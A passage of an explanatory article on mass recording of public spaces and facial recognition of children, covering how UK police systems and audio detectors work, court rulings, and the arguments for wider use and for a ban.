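# Mass recording of public spaces and facial recognition of children: the policy debate

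## How faces are recognised and sounds detected in public places

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to identify people. Police forces, transport operators, shops and schools connect it to cameras, and some public places now also have microphones with software that detects gunshots, screams or chosen words. Mass recording means that this equipment records everyone present, most of whom nobody is looking for. Children are central to the dispute. Supporters point to missing children found and offenders caught, while opponents object that the equipment also captures the faces and voices of all the children who pass by. Some people want wide use, some want a ban, and others would permit limited uses under a law written for the purpose.

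This section draws mostly on British police procedures, which are published in unusual detail. More than three million faces passed live facial recognition cameras in London in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The force has also tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, and plans to install them in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

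### A child walks past a police van

A nine-year-old girl whom the police are not looking for might, on her walk home from school, approach a police van with a camera on its roof and a sign nearby announcing that live facial recognition is in operation. The British government guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes a similar setup.

Before the van arrived, officers compiled a watchlist, the set of images of people they were seeking. Software turned each image into a face template, a list of numbers computed from the features of the face. People cannot interpret these numbers, but two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists, while pictures of different people usually do not. Each maker's software uses its own kind of template, so a police force that switches to another maker's software has to process all the original images again.

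The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for police forces in England and Wales, describes what happens next. The girl enters the zone of recognition, the patch of pavement where the camera can get a usable picture. The software first detects that the picture contains a face, without identifying whose it is. It then computes her template, compares it with every template on the watchlist, and scores each comparison for similarity. If a score exceeds a threshold set beforehand, the system alerts an officer.

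None of the girl's scores comes near the threshold for a match. In that case, the system immediately deletes her template, the set of numbers that could identify her, and blurs her face on the operator's screen, according to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment that upheld the London force's policy. The police have up to 31 days to delete the footage of her walking home.

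Now suppose her parents reported her missing that morning and an officer added her photograph to the watchlist. Her score crosses the threshold. An officer compares the two images and decides whether they show the same child, allowing for poor light, a hat, or a face turned towards the ground. Under the London policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, and it is not enough on its own for an arrest, a search or detention. The force deletes the watchlist within 24 hours. Norfolk Police keep data from an alert for 24 hours, whereas the national guidance gives forces up to 31 days to delete a false alert.

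### What the threshold does

Two photographs of the same girl never give identical templates. She may have turned her head, for example, or the picture on file may be two years old. Her score against her own photograph therefore varies, and it can sometimes be lower than the score of a stranger who looks like her. Someone has to choose a cut-off score for a match, and no cut-off perfectly separates the right matches from the wrong ones.

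The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines two measures of a facial recognition system's accuracy. The true positive identification rate is the share of passers-by on the watchlist whom the system correctly flags. If ten of them pass and it flags nine, the rate is 90%. The false positive identification rate is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. If it flags one in every 1,000 of them, the rate is 0.1%.

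Raising the threshold lowers both. Imagine that the College's figures come from a threshold of 0.60, that the one unlucky stranger scored 0.62, and that two of the nine correct matches scored 0.61 and 0.63. At a threshold of 0.64 the false alert disappears. So do the two weak correct matches, and the true positive identification rate falls from 90% to 70%. The software has only the score to go on, so it cannot drop the wrong alerts and keep the right ones. These scores are invented, but the step is a real one: in July 2024 the Metropolitan Police went from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. (A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the faces belong to one person.)

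The right threshold depends on who is on the watchlist. A police force searching for a child in immediate danger might reasonably accept approaching more people by mistake than one searching for shoplifters.

An officer cannot tell from either rate how far to trust a given alert. If 10,000 people pass a system with the same 90% and 0.1% rates, and ten of them are on the watchlist, it flags nine of the ten and about ten of the other 9,990. More than half of its alerts are wrong, even though the false positive identification rate is only 0.1%. London's system has done far better. Holgate and Farbey report that 2.1% of its alerts were false between January and early September 2024. The share of false alerts can still be high wherever very few of the people passing are on the watchlist.

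False alerts are easier to measure than misses, because an officer examines every alert but the statistics don't record a missing child who walks past without triggering one. To estimate how many people the system misses, police forces can add pictures of officers and staff to a test watchlist and have those people walk through the crowd. Because these volunteers are adults, the test does not measure how well the system finds nine-year-olds.

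### Searching afterwards, and checking one face against one

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to search for an unknown face in a stored image from a security camera, phone or video doorbell. In the Metropolitan Police procedure, a user confirms which face to search for, and the software computes a template, compares it with a library of images and scores each comparison. The factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that British forces mostly search photographs taken on arrest. A trained operator then judges the results by eye.

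The two methods carry different risks for passers-by. The van computes a template for everyone, then discards nearly all of them. A retrospective search computes templates only for the faces that somebody selects, but the footage may come from any camera, and there is no van or sign to warn people that a search might follow. An ordinary security camera that films a child today creates no template, but a search of the footage next month may create one.

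A phone app falls between the two, letting an officer photograph a person in the street and immediately search for a match. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, 100 Metropolitan Police officers are trialling the app.

In all these searches the software has to pick one person out of many. One-to-one verification, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, only checks whether two images show the same person. It is easier largely because it makes a single comparison. If each comparison has a small chance *p* of producing a false match, a search of a list of *N* people has a chance of about *N* × *p*. Tests of the London system fit this well. At a threshold of 0.60, a passer-by's chance of a false alert was 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000, which is roughly 1 in 60 million per comparison in both cases. Verification also usually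 involves someone who is facing the camera and holding still, so good results at a school door or on a phone are weak evidence of how well the software works on a crowded street.

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, but comparisons between family members are not. In February 2024 the London system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with the watchlist image of his brother.

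### What a microphone can keep

Sound systems vary more than camera systems, and describing them all as "listening" obscures most of the differences. Many devices hold the last few seconds or minutes of sound in a rolling buffer, a small memory in which new audio continually overwrites the old. The device keeps none of this audio unless the software detects something, in which case it can save the sound from just before the detection as well as after it. The buffer is needed because a sound such as a gunshot is over by the time the software has classified it.

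Sound event detection classifies noises without transcribing speech. The software cuts the audio into short windows, measures the energy at each pitch, and scores the pattern against categories such as gunshot, breaking glass or scream. It sends an alert when a score passes a threshold, and setting that threshold involves the same trade-off as for faces. Children make this harder because their shrieks during play can sound much like shrieks of fear. Any clip the device saves will still include whatever people nearby were saying.

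Keyword detection systems respond to chosen words. *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices* (Malkin, Egelman and Wagner, 2019) describes how this works in the most familiar example, the home voice assistant. A model on the device detects the "wake-word". The device then records until the speaker pauses or a time limit runs out, and sends the recording to the company's servers, where software transcribes it and interprets the request. At the time, the companies stored both audio and transcript indefinitely unless the user deleted them. Devices also activated by accident, and in some cases sent entire conversations to third parties.

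A keyword system in a corridor or a station can use the same technology as a home device that responds to a wake-word. People at home say the wake-word because they want the device to respond, whereas in a public place the operator picks the words, and a child who says one may not know that a list exists.

Full recording with automatic transcription needs no trigger. The system stores everything, software turns the speech into text, and anyone with access can later search the text for a name or phrase, including one that nobody thought important when a child said it. This resembles retrospective facial recognition, except that a searchable text of everyone's speech exists before anyone has picked out a person to investigate.

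| System | What remains | Who can hear or read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound event detection | Time, place and type of sound; sometimes a short clip | Staff who receive the alert, who hear speech only if there is a clip |
| Keyword detection | An alert or a tag; often the audio around the word and a transcript | Staff who review alerts, and the supplier if its servers process the speech |
| Full recording with transcription | All the audio and a searchable text, until the operator deletes them | Anyone with access to the archive, now or later |

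The rows describe typical arrangements, and a particular installation may keep more or less data. The same microphone could often support all three, and people walking underneath it would not notice a change of software.

### Sought, scanned or enrolled

Police can use these systems to look for a particular child. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to find a missing 14-year-old girl whom they believed to be at high risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. A missing child may not want to be found. The same factsheet describes a 15-year-old, believed missing, who refused to give officers his name until they identified him with the phone app. Children can also be on a watchlist as suspects. The College of Policing tells forces to record, for each deployment, whether the watchlist includes anyone they believe to be under 18 or under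 13.

Far more often the child is a passer-by, like the nine-year-old at the van. She gains nothing directly from the scan, but she needs the system not to mistake her for somebody else, and to delete her data.

To enrol a pupil in a facial recognition system, a school takes her picture and stores a template under her name. It then uses the template day after day, for instance to charge her lunch to the right account, so the system works only if the school keeps the template. Unlike police scanning passers-by from a van, the school can ask the pupil and her parents for permission first.

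The UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) lists factors that affect how serious an intrusion on privacy is, and several of them distinguish these children's situations. They include whether the person handed over the data voluntarily, openly and with explicit consent, whether she is the subject of an investigation, and whether the data was collected for another purpose. One girl could be in all three positions within a week, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others. For example, the rescue of a missing 14-year-old is a reason to put missing children on watchlists, but not to scan faces in a lunch queue.

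### Biometric data and proportionality

Biometric data, in the British definition that the Home Office quotes, is personal data that results from technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural traits and "allows or confirms" that person's unique identification. An ordinary photograph of a child is not biometric data merely because it shows her face, but a template computed from it is. Similarly, a recording of a child's voice becomes a source of biometric data when software analyses it to establish who is speaking, whereas an alert that reads only "breaking glass" identifies nobody. Recordings that are not used this way can still cause harm, since a transcript of a private conversation can reveal much more than a template.

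An intrusion is proportionate if its aim justifies it and it goes no further than necessary. Under the London policy, the officer who authorises a deployment must consider whether it is likely to achieve a policing objective, whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same thing, and whether the benefit fairly balances the interference with the rights of everyone affected. If officers wanted to park the van at a school gate to find one missing pupil, but teachers who know her could stand there instead, the plan would fail the second test. The third would also be harder to satisfy, because the policy classes schools as inherently sensitive places.

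Proportionality depends heavily on how one counts the people who are scanned without triggering an alert. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, in a case against South Wales Police, that the effect on each such person is negligible and does not become weightier because many others are scanned too. Under the London policy, however, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. Holgate and Farbey did not have to choose between these views, because the claimants in their case did not argue proportionality. If the effects are added together, three million brief scans are a large intrusion that needs a strong justification, whereas on the Court of Appeal's approach they are a very small intrusion repeated many times.

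## The case for recording and recognising people in public

Supporters of live facial recognition tend to agree with the Court of Appeal that each scan is a tiny intrusion, which they weigh against the arrest of a rapist or the rescue of a child. Britain's Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called the technology "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching" in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which announced plans for a law on police use. Sir Mark Rowley, who leads the Metropolitan Police, said after his force's High Court victory that the real question now was why anyone would choose not to use it.

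Such statements rest on several separate arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others. Most concern searches for particular people, but Nick Bostrom and David Brin have considered a society in which cameras record nearly everyone.

### Looking for a face in a crowd

Supporters argue that if it is acceptable for a police officer to search a crowd for a wanted person, using software to do so is acceptable too. An officer may stand outside a station with a photograph of a wanted man and look at everybody who comes out, without their consent or any reason to suspect them. Software makes the same comparison faster and with thousands of photographs at once, and an officer still decides whether to stop anyone.

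In *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology* (2026), Rowley also argued from history, saying that fingerprinting and body-worn cameras both worried the public at first and that the police now depend on them. He stressed that software that searches video had saved 454 officer days of viewing in 23 major investigations with more than 16,000 hours of security footage.

Rowley also calls live facial recognition fairer than stop and search, because an alert is nearly three times as likely to lead to an arrest. But many people are on a watchlist because the police already want to arrest them, so a higher arrest rate is to be expected, which weakens the comparison. The higher rate still means fewer fruitless stops for each arrest, which is a gain if the cameras replace some searches rather than adding to them.

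The main reply is that the software does something an officer with a photograph does not. In *Crime and Policing Bill Committee Stage Day 10*, a speech in the House of Lords, the Green peer Jenny Jones (2026) compared facial recognition to police stopping people at random and checking their fingerprints against a database. She was answering Lord Blencathra, who had denied that it was a blanket surveillance tool. The scan takes none of a passer-by's time, like an officer's glance, but it also measures her body, like a fingerprint check. Both sides agree about what the software does but disagree about which of these features matters more.

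### What a passer-by loses

Supporters usually locate the harm of surveillance in what somebody later does with the data, so they argue that police can't misuse what they don't keep. London's system discards the template of anyone who does not match. Mistakes are also rare, by Rowley's account, with 12 false alerts among the more than three million faces scanned in 2025, none of which led to an arrest. Signs announce the cameras, so the surveillance isn't secret. On these premises, a passer-by loses almost nothing, and even a modest benefit to public safety outweighs that loss.

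The Scottish Police Authority (2025) lists deterrence among the claims for live facial recognition, but a sign announcing the cameras that deters a wanted man from committing a crime in one street can also lead him to go to the next street instead.

Opponents reply that the check itself is wrong, even if the result is deleted afterwards. Jenny Jones argued that people in Britain do not have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something, and that the cameras reverse this principle for everyone within range. The Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned about 1.9 million faces to achieve 1,000 arrests, or 1,900 for each arrest. How people judge that figure depends on this disagreement, because anyone who thinks one deleted scan is harmless will think the same of 1,900.

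### A missing child

A child who has run away or been abducted may be in more danger with every hour. Officers can show her photograph to only so many people, but cameras at a station's exits can compare every passing face with it. Supporters argue that finding her hours sooner justifies briefly scanning the faces of several thousand strangers. In *Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) called facial recognition a crucial tool for locating missing people. Police Scotland has suggested placing cameras at transport hubs to look for young children and other high-risk missing people, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner launches consultation on LFR with police*.

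A weakness of the argument from urgency is that a camera has to be running when the missing child walks past. London's lamppost cameras operate only while officers are present for a planned operation, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), and nobody can predict when or where a child will disappear. The argument therefore supports running cameras all day at every station, which is more than most people who make it ask for.

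India has too many photographs of missing children and children in care institutions to match by hand. In The Better India's *Delhi Police Reunites 2930 Missing Children With Families in Just 5 Days*, Bhuwan Ribhu of Bachpan Bachao Andolan, a child rights group that campaigns for facial recognition, put the number of missing children at almost 200,000 and the number in care institutions at about 90,000. Some of the missing children are in these institutions. Comparing every photograph in one group with every photograph in the other would take 18 billion comparisons, or about 570 years for a person making one comparison a second, day and night. The Delhi police tried facial recognition software in 2018, after the city's High Court intervened.

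Ribhu's argument is hard to answer, but it supports only retrospective facial recognition. The software compares stored pictures of children already in the state's care with stored pictures of missing children. It doesn't have to scan crowds, so someone who wants every live camera switched off could still support it.

### Checking offenders against court conditions

British courts can restrict what a convicted sex offender does after his release, for example by forbidding him to be alone with children. Police officers cannot follow him around to see whether he obeys. Supporters argue that the court has already taken away the offender's freedom to do these things, that the police have a duty to enforce the order, and that street cameras may help them detect breaches they would otherwise miss.

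Supporters point to a case from January 2025. Cameras in Denmark Hill, south London, flagged a 73-year-old registered sex offender, and the officers who stopped him noticed that he was with a six-year-old girl, whom the cameras had not recognised. A court had banned him from being alone with any child under 14. He had collected her from school as a favour to her mother, according to the BBC's *Sex offender spotted with child by face ID cameras*. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025), who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland, adds that the mother did not know about his convictions and that he had a knife hidden in his belt buckle. He received a two-year sentence. A police visit to his home at another time might have found nothing wrong.

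It is less clear how often such checks uncover a breach. Rowley said in June 2026 that one in three registered sex offenders his officers stopped were breaching their conditions. A year earlier, the Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* (2025) gave a figure of 21%, apparently for everyone with court conditions, including stalkers. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven (8%) for breaches. These figures cover different groups, but in each group most stops uncovered no breach.

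Opponents can therefore object that the police are stopping many people who have served their sentences and are obeying the court. Supporters will answer that a brief conversation is a reasonable condition of living freely after such a crime. The larger burden falls on the other people in the street, because the cameras can find an offender only by scanning everyone around him.

### The Scottish commissioner

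Brian Plastow, the Scottish commissioner, supports live facial recognition, although his job is to oversee the police, who have never used it in Scotland. In June 2025 he argued that human rights law allows the state to interfere with privacy where that is lawful and necessary to protect the rights of others. Scottish police officers also have a statutory duty to protect life, which he takes to cover people who have not yet been harmed. Scotland has more than 7,000 registered sex offenders, and 81% of its domestic abuse incidents involve a male offender and a female victim. He thinks the public debate focuses on civil liberties and neglects these victims, so the police should at least have the option of using live facial recognition.

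He calculates that live facial recognition accounted for only about 0.6% of the Metropolitan Police's arrests in 2024. But he warned in *Criminal Justice Committee* (2026), a letter to the Scottish Parliament, that organised crime groups may move north if every force in England and Wales has the technology and Scotland does not.

Plastow has become more insistent on legal safeguards. In June 2025 he was content to leave the decision to Scotland's Chief Constable, but by March 2026 he was warning that without an Act of Parliament the cameras could turn ordinary citizens into "digital suspects". He called such an Act the gold standard, a revised statutory code of practice silver, and the reliance on general police powers in England and Wales bronze. In *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) in UK Policing* (2026), a letter to Scotland's justice secretary, he complained that England and Wales had paid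 for the technology before proposing a law. He still thinks the police should have it, though he accepts much of its opponents' description. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, quotes him calling it "highly intrusive" and a form of "mass public surveillance".

*From ambivalence to assurance* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that Scottish shops already use live facial recognition against shoplifters. It asks why the governing party would trust a supermarket with the technology more than a Chief Constable who is looking for murderers and paedophiles. One answer is that the police can arrest and search people, whereas a supermarket can at most throw them out. Another is that both shops and police should face restrictions.

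Rowley disagrees with Plastow about legislation. He argues that the police already answer to human rights and data protection law and at least five regulators, and that they will fall behind criminals if they have to wait for a new Act before using each new tool. Some senior officers, however, told a member of Parliament that the lack of a specific law makes them reluctant to use the technology, according to Hansard's *Facial Recognition* (2024), the record of a parliamentary debate.

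Both men cite public support. Rowley puts it at around 80% in London. Plastow reports that 65% were in favour and 22% opposed in Scotland in 2026, with support down from 72% a year earlier. The Scottish survey asked a fair question about identifying people who may be wanted by the police, but it didn't mention that everybody else would be scanned too.

### Recording everyone, all the time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a danger that a police watchlist could not address, because nobody would know in advance who posed it. Suppose someone discovers how to destroy a city with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, and the method spreads. Almost everyone would leave it alone, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more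 than 8,000 attackers. Because nobody can make the world forget the method and the materials are everywhere, he argues that the only remaining defence is to watch everyone closely enough to stop each attack during its preparation.

Bostrom illustrates what that might involve with a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones stream encrypted video and sound to software that classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the stream to a monitoring station, where an official watches, listens and decides whether to question the wearer through the device or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them.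 He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

He thinks something like this could be justified if a technology would otherwise make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. The system would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning, so he considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

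Bostrom concedes that surveillance carries serious dangers. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who felt they were always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. Even an unused system would carry a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He offers only one reason in favour of surveillance and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his argument, though its author acknowledged this limit in a later discussion.

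The main objection is that the system could itself cause a catastrophe, because a government able to stop any act it forbids could also stop every attempt to remove it, so a tyranny might never end. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use. He does not say how likely such safeguards are to work in practice, which is a large gap because the case for building the system early depends on them.

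Bostrom's argument gives little support to street cameras, because it requires almost perfect prevention, which cameras on a few streets cannot provide. But he also describes how a society could reach total surveillance without an emergency, by accepting one useful extension of surveillance after another. He lists preventing child abuse among the likely reasons for those extensions.

### Watching in both directions

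David Brin, a science fiction writer and physicist, assumes that the powerful will watch everyone else whatever the law says. The IAPP's *How Do We Stop Big Brother?* reports that he challenged an audience to name one time when an elite had let anyone take away its ability to look. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argues that the public should watch the powerful in return. By his reasoning, if police cameras film the street, citizens should be able to see into the police station. Brin thinks people stay free when they can hold the state to account, and that secrecy makes this harder.

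Brin also thinks that openness protects privacy. *In Defense of a Transparent Society* gives the example of a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop on the next table because the people there would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, everyone would feel more private, but a snoop could press an ear to the paper unnoticed.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replies that mutual exposure is fair only between equals. When a police officer demands a man's identification, she can search databases for his name and open a file on him. If he asks for hers, he gains no comparable power. Schneier still wants officials to be recorded, and describes a 17-year-old suspect in New York who secretly recorded his own interrogation on a music player. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. After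 the recording came out, prosecutors offered the boy a shorter sentence and the detective faced perjury charges.

Both men would point cameras at the police, but they disagree about whether cameras should also record everybody else. Brin objects that somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and that the powerful will control the decision. That is a good objection, but his restaurant is a poor model of a street with facial recognition, because diners can see who is looking at them. A girl of six or nine who walks past a camera cannot see which watchlist the software is using or who searches the footage a month later, and she is too young to hold anyone to account. His argument is more persuasive as a demand on police forces that already have cameras, for instance to publish their error rates and keep searches open to inspection.

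### Facts and values in these arguments

Each argument combines a claim that evidence could test with a judgment that it could not.

| Argument | Claim of fact | Judgment of value |
|---|---|---|
| Software only speeds up an officer's search | It finds wanted people faster than officers do | Whether measuring every face is a faster kind of looking or a new kind of search |
| People who do not match lose little | The police delete the data, and false alerts are rare | Whether a check without suspicion is wrong even if no data remains |
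| A missing child is in danger by the hour | Cameras find children sooner than other methods | How many strangers the police may scan to find one child |
| Cameras help enforce court conditions | Street checks reveal breaches that other checks miss | How much supervision an offender should accept after his sentence |
| Bostrom: only monitoring everyone could stop some attacks | Mass destruction may become easy, and nothing less would prevent it | How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting |
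| Brin: people should watch the watchers | Citizens can in practice see what the authorities do | Whether equal exposure is fair between unequal parties |

The missing-child argument depends most on facts. If the cameras never found a child, this justification would fail, however few people they scanned. The argument from deletion depends most on values, because Rowley and Jenny Jones could agree on every error rate and deletion time and still disagree about whether the police should be allowed to check the identity of people they do not suspect.

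## The case for a ban

Opponents of live facial recognition accept that the police should look for missing children and dangerous offenders, but they object to scanning everyone else to find them. Some of their complaints concern mistakes, which better software could reduce, but most of their arguments for a ban would apply equally to a system that made no mistakes.

### A ban, or a halt until there is a law

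European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, goes furthest, calling for a full ban on what it calls biometric mass surveillance, the untargeted use of people's faces, voices or other bodily traits to watch them in public. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for allowing exceptions to its ban on live biometric surveillance by police.

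In its *Submission to the UK Home Office Consultation on a Legal framework* (2026), the British charity Privacy International asks the government to prohibit both live facial recognition and the phone app that officers use in the street. Under its proposal, the police could still search stored images for missing people or suspects in serious crimes if a judge approved.

Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* also calls for a ban on live use or, if the government refuses, rules at least as strict as the EU's. Its rule for stored images is stricter than Privacy International's. The police could search only for people suspected of certain serious offences, and only in databases of known offenders. Read literally, this rule would forbid the Delhi police from matching photographs of missing children with photographs of children in care, a use that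 few people on either side of the debate would want to stop.

In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, support a bill to stop federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait. The bill is in practice an indefinite ban, though its sponsors call it a moratorium. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that only another Act of Congress could lift it.

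Others want a halt until there is a law. Zoë Garbett, writing as a Green member of the London Assembly, called on the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition immediately in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). She would then accept a law limiting its use to the most serious and urgent crimes. In August 2026 eight groups, including Big Brother Watch and the EFF, asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plans "at least until Parliament has legislated", in a letter that Open Rights Group (2026) also signed. Liberty, another signatory, says it is legitimate to think the police should never use the technology, but is seeking safeguards because the government is committed to it.

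A good enough statute would satisfy people who want only a halt, but several of the arguments for a ban, if right, count against any statute that permits live scanning.

### Searching everyone to find a few

Big Brother Watch, like Jenny Jones in the House of Lords, objects that the cameras check the identity of people nobody suspects. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, compares a face scan to a fingerprint check, as Jones does. In Davis Vanguard's *Face Recognition and the ‘Trump Terror’* (2025), he adds that a US court recently barred officers from taking fingerprints during brief street stops, even from people they reasonably suspect of a crime. If the same rule applied to faces, the police could hardly scan a crowd of people they do not suspect.

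A system without errors would still search everybody, so this argument loses nothing as accuracy improves.

Supporters reply that scans are deleted quickly, but the letter to Nottinghamshire Police argues that the intrusion has already happened when the software processes the scan. An officer who looked into every bag at a station exit and instantly forgot the contents would still have searched the bags. But a bag search takes time and shows a stranger what is inside, whereas a scan delays nobody and, without an alert, reveals nothing to anyone. That makes it easier to agree with the Court of Appeal that the effect on each person is negligible. Privacy International's claim that live scanning "can never" be proportionate therefore needs a further premise, either that tiny intrusions add up across millions of people or that a search without suspicion is wrong however slight the intrusion.

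A more practical objection does not depend on either premise. Big Brother Watch points out that the police are not required to try other ways of finding someone, such as visiting their home, before putting them on a watchlist. Of the 962 arrests in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report, 549 were of people wanted on court warrants, according to Privacy International. The figures do not show how many of these people officers could have found at home. Someone who supports the cameras could accept this objection and call for a rule that the police try a home visit first.

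An officer reviews every alert, which supporters of facial recognition cite as a safeguard. Even a perfect review would not answer the objection to searching without suspicion, because the software has already searched everyone before an officer sees an alert. Review gives some protection against wrong matches, but it worked badly for Shaun Thompson, whom the London system matched with his brother. Big Brother Watch says officers held him for almost 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest.

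### Going unrecognised in public

A woman who walks into a clinic knows that people on the pavement can see her, but she relies on hardly any of them knowing who she is. The letter to Nottinghamshire Police lists activities that people might avoid if they lost this anonymity, including seeking medical or legal advice, talking to journalists, voting, protesting, and expressing their sexual or religious identity. Some of these matter to teenagers as much as to adults. A 15-year-old may have good reasons to keep a visit to a sexual health clinic or a mosque secret.

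Privacy International cites the case of a man who protested alone in the Moscow underground. The police took images of him from social media and station cameras, and several days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him on the underground. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The software had identified him correctly, and a more accurate system would only have been more useful to the police.

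London's cameras leave nearly everyone anonymous only while watchlists are short, because officers learn a passer-by's name only if that person is on the list. Privacy International reports that the watchlists have grown from about 6,500 people to more than 16,000. Britain's passport database, which the police have already used for retrospective searches, covers 46 million people. If the police loaded it into a live system, almost no adult citizen would remain anonymous, and the public might see no change in the van or its sign.

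Errors currently help to prevent police from checking passers-by against very large watchlists. At the London system's tested rate of about one false match in 60 million comparisons, a list of 46 million people would produce roughly three false matches for every four passers-by, more than officers could handle. A system that made no mistakes would remove this obstacle, so the anonymity argument for a ban becomes stronger as the software improves.

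Another reply is that people in Britain have lived with street cameras for decades. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, notes that campaigners opposed those cameras too, and that most people now consider them indispensable. He adds that a ban would have prevented the police from using facial recognition to arrest more than 900 wanted people in a single year. But the police would have caught some of these people by other means, so a ban would have prevented fewer arrests than that, though probably still a substantial number.

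The comparison with older cameras is less persuasive. To identify a woman outside a clinic from ordinary footage, someone has to watch it and recognize her, which takes so much work that the police rarely do it without a reason. Facial recognition removes most of that work, so accepting ordinary cameras does not mean accepting facial recognition.

### A face that nobody can replace

A person whose face data leaks cannot replace it the way a bank replaces a leaked card number. Big Brother Watch observes that faces are hard to conceal and impossible to change without significant cost or injury. Even perfectly accurate facial recognition would not prevent leaks, because hackers and careless staff cause them, not recognition errors.

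For passers-by, deletion is a good reply to the argument about data theft, since nobody can steal a deleted face template. The police keep the footage for longer, but a thief who only wants a picture of a stranger's face can often find one online. A leak from a watchlist or a school's database is worse because it also reveals whose face it is and why the organisation holds it. If a girl changes schools after such a leak, anyone with the file and the right software could still recognise her at the new one. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger argument for strict limits on enrolling children than for a ban on scanning crowds.

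### A record that begins in childhood

A record that begins when a child is six can follow her for 70 years or more, and she is too young to object when it starts. This argument applies to children who have been put on a watchlist, enrolled in a system or recorded, but not to a child whose facial template the system deletes, because no record remains.

According to Privacy International, the news organisation Liberty Investigates found hundreds of children on police watchlists, some as young as 12, and the forces had not recorded why. The letter to Nottinghamshire Police refers to press reports that the force has a list of "young people believed to be causing the most problems", some aged 11. According to the Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Police deploy facial recognition technology to help identify criminals* (2026), the watchlist for the cameras will list people suspected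 of serious crimes such as robbery and sexual offences. It is therefore unclear whether the police will use the cameras to look for these children.

The groups behind the letter fear that such stops could make children see the police as adversaries. They cite a 14-year-old boy whom the system misidentified in Romford, east London. Two academic observers described him as "visibly distressed and clearly intimidated". Better software would have prevented that error, but the police would still stop an 11-year-old sought for causing a nuisance if the system identified the child correctly. The groups argue that the police already know many such children and have gentler ways to find them.

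Supporters of facial recognition can propose a minimum age for watchlists, or a rule that the police delete a child's record when she turns 18. Either would answer much of this objection, provided it remained in force until then.

### Cameras that outlast their rules

Many opponents distrust safeguards because a later government can weaken them while keeping the equipment. Big Brother Watch warns, for example, that if a law allowed live facial recognition for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, a government could extend it to a lesser offence by raising that offence's maximum sentence, without any debate about facial recognition. The group therefore wants the law to name each offence.

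EDRi has a similar worry about exceptions. It says no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public before the AI Act, so a law that prohibits it except for certain purposes could serve as a "blueprint" for using it. The British government announced an increase to 50 facial recognition vans while it was still consulting the public on what the law should permit.

A later parliament could repeal either a safeguard or a ban. Police could change how they use their cameras the day after a safeguard was repealed, but after the repeal of a ban they would first have to buy equipment and train staff, which would give people time to object. This advantage is smaller where software can run on existing street cameras, which a ban on facial recognition would leave in place. The argument for a ban does not depend on the technology making errors, since a government that wanted to find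 its critics would be more dangerous with a system that found all of them.

Searching for missing children is the hardest exception to refuse. To search a station for one girl, the police must already have cameras, software and trained operators, which they could then use to look for other people. A full ban avoids that risk, but it would have stopped South Wales Police from using live facial recognition to look for the missing 14-year-old girl. They might have found her another way, or too late. Anyone who supports a full ban has to accept that it may sometimes lead to a child being seriously harmed, and how often depends on how many children the cameras actually find.

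### What speech gives away

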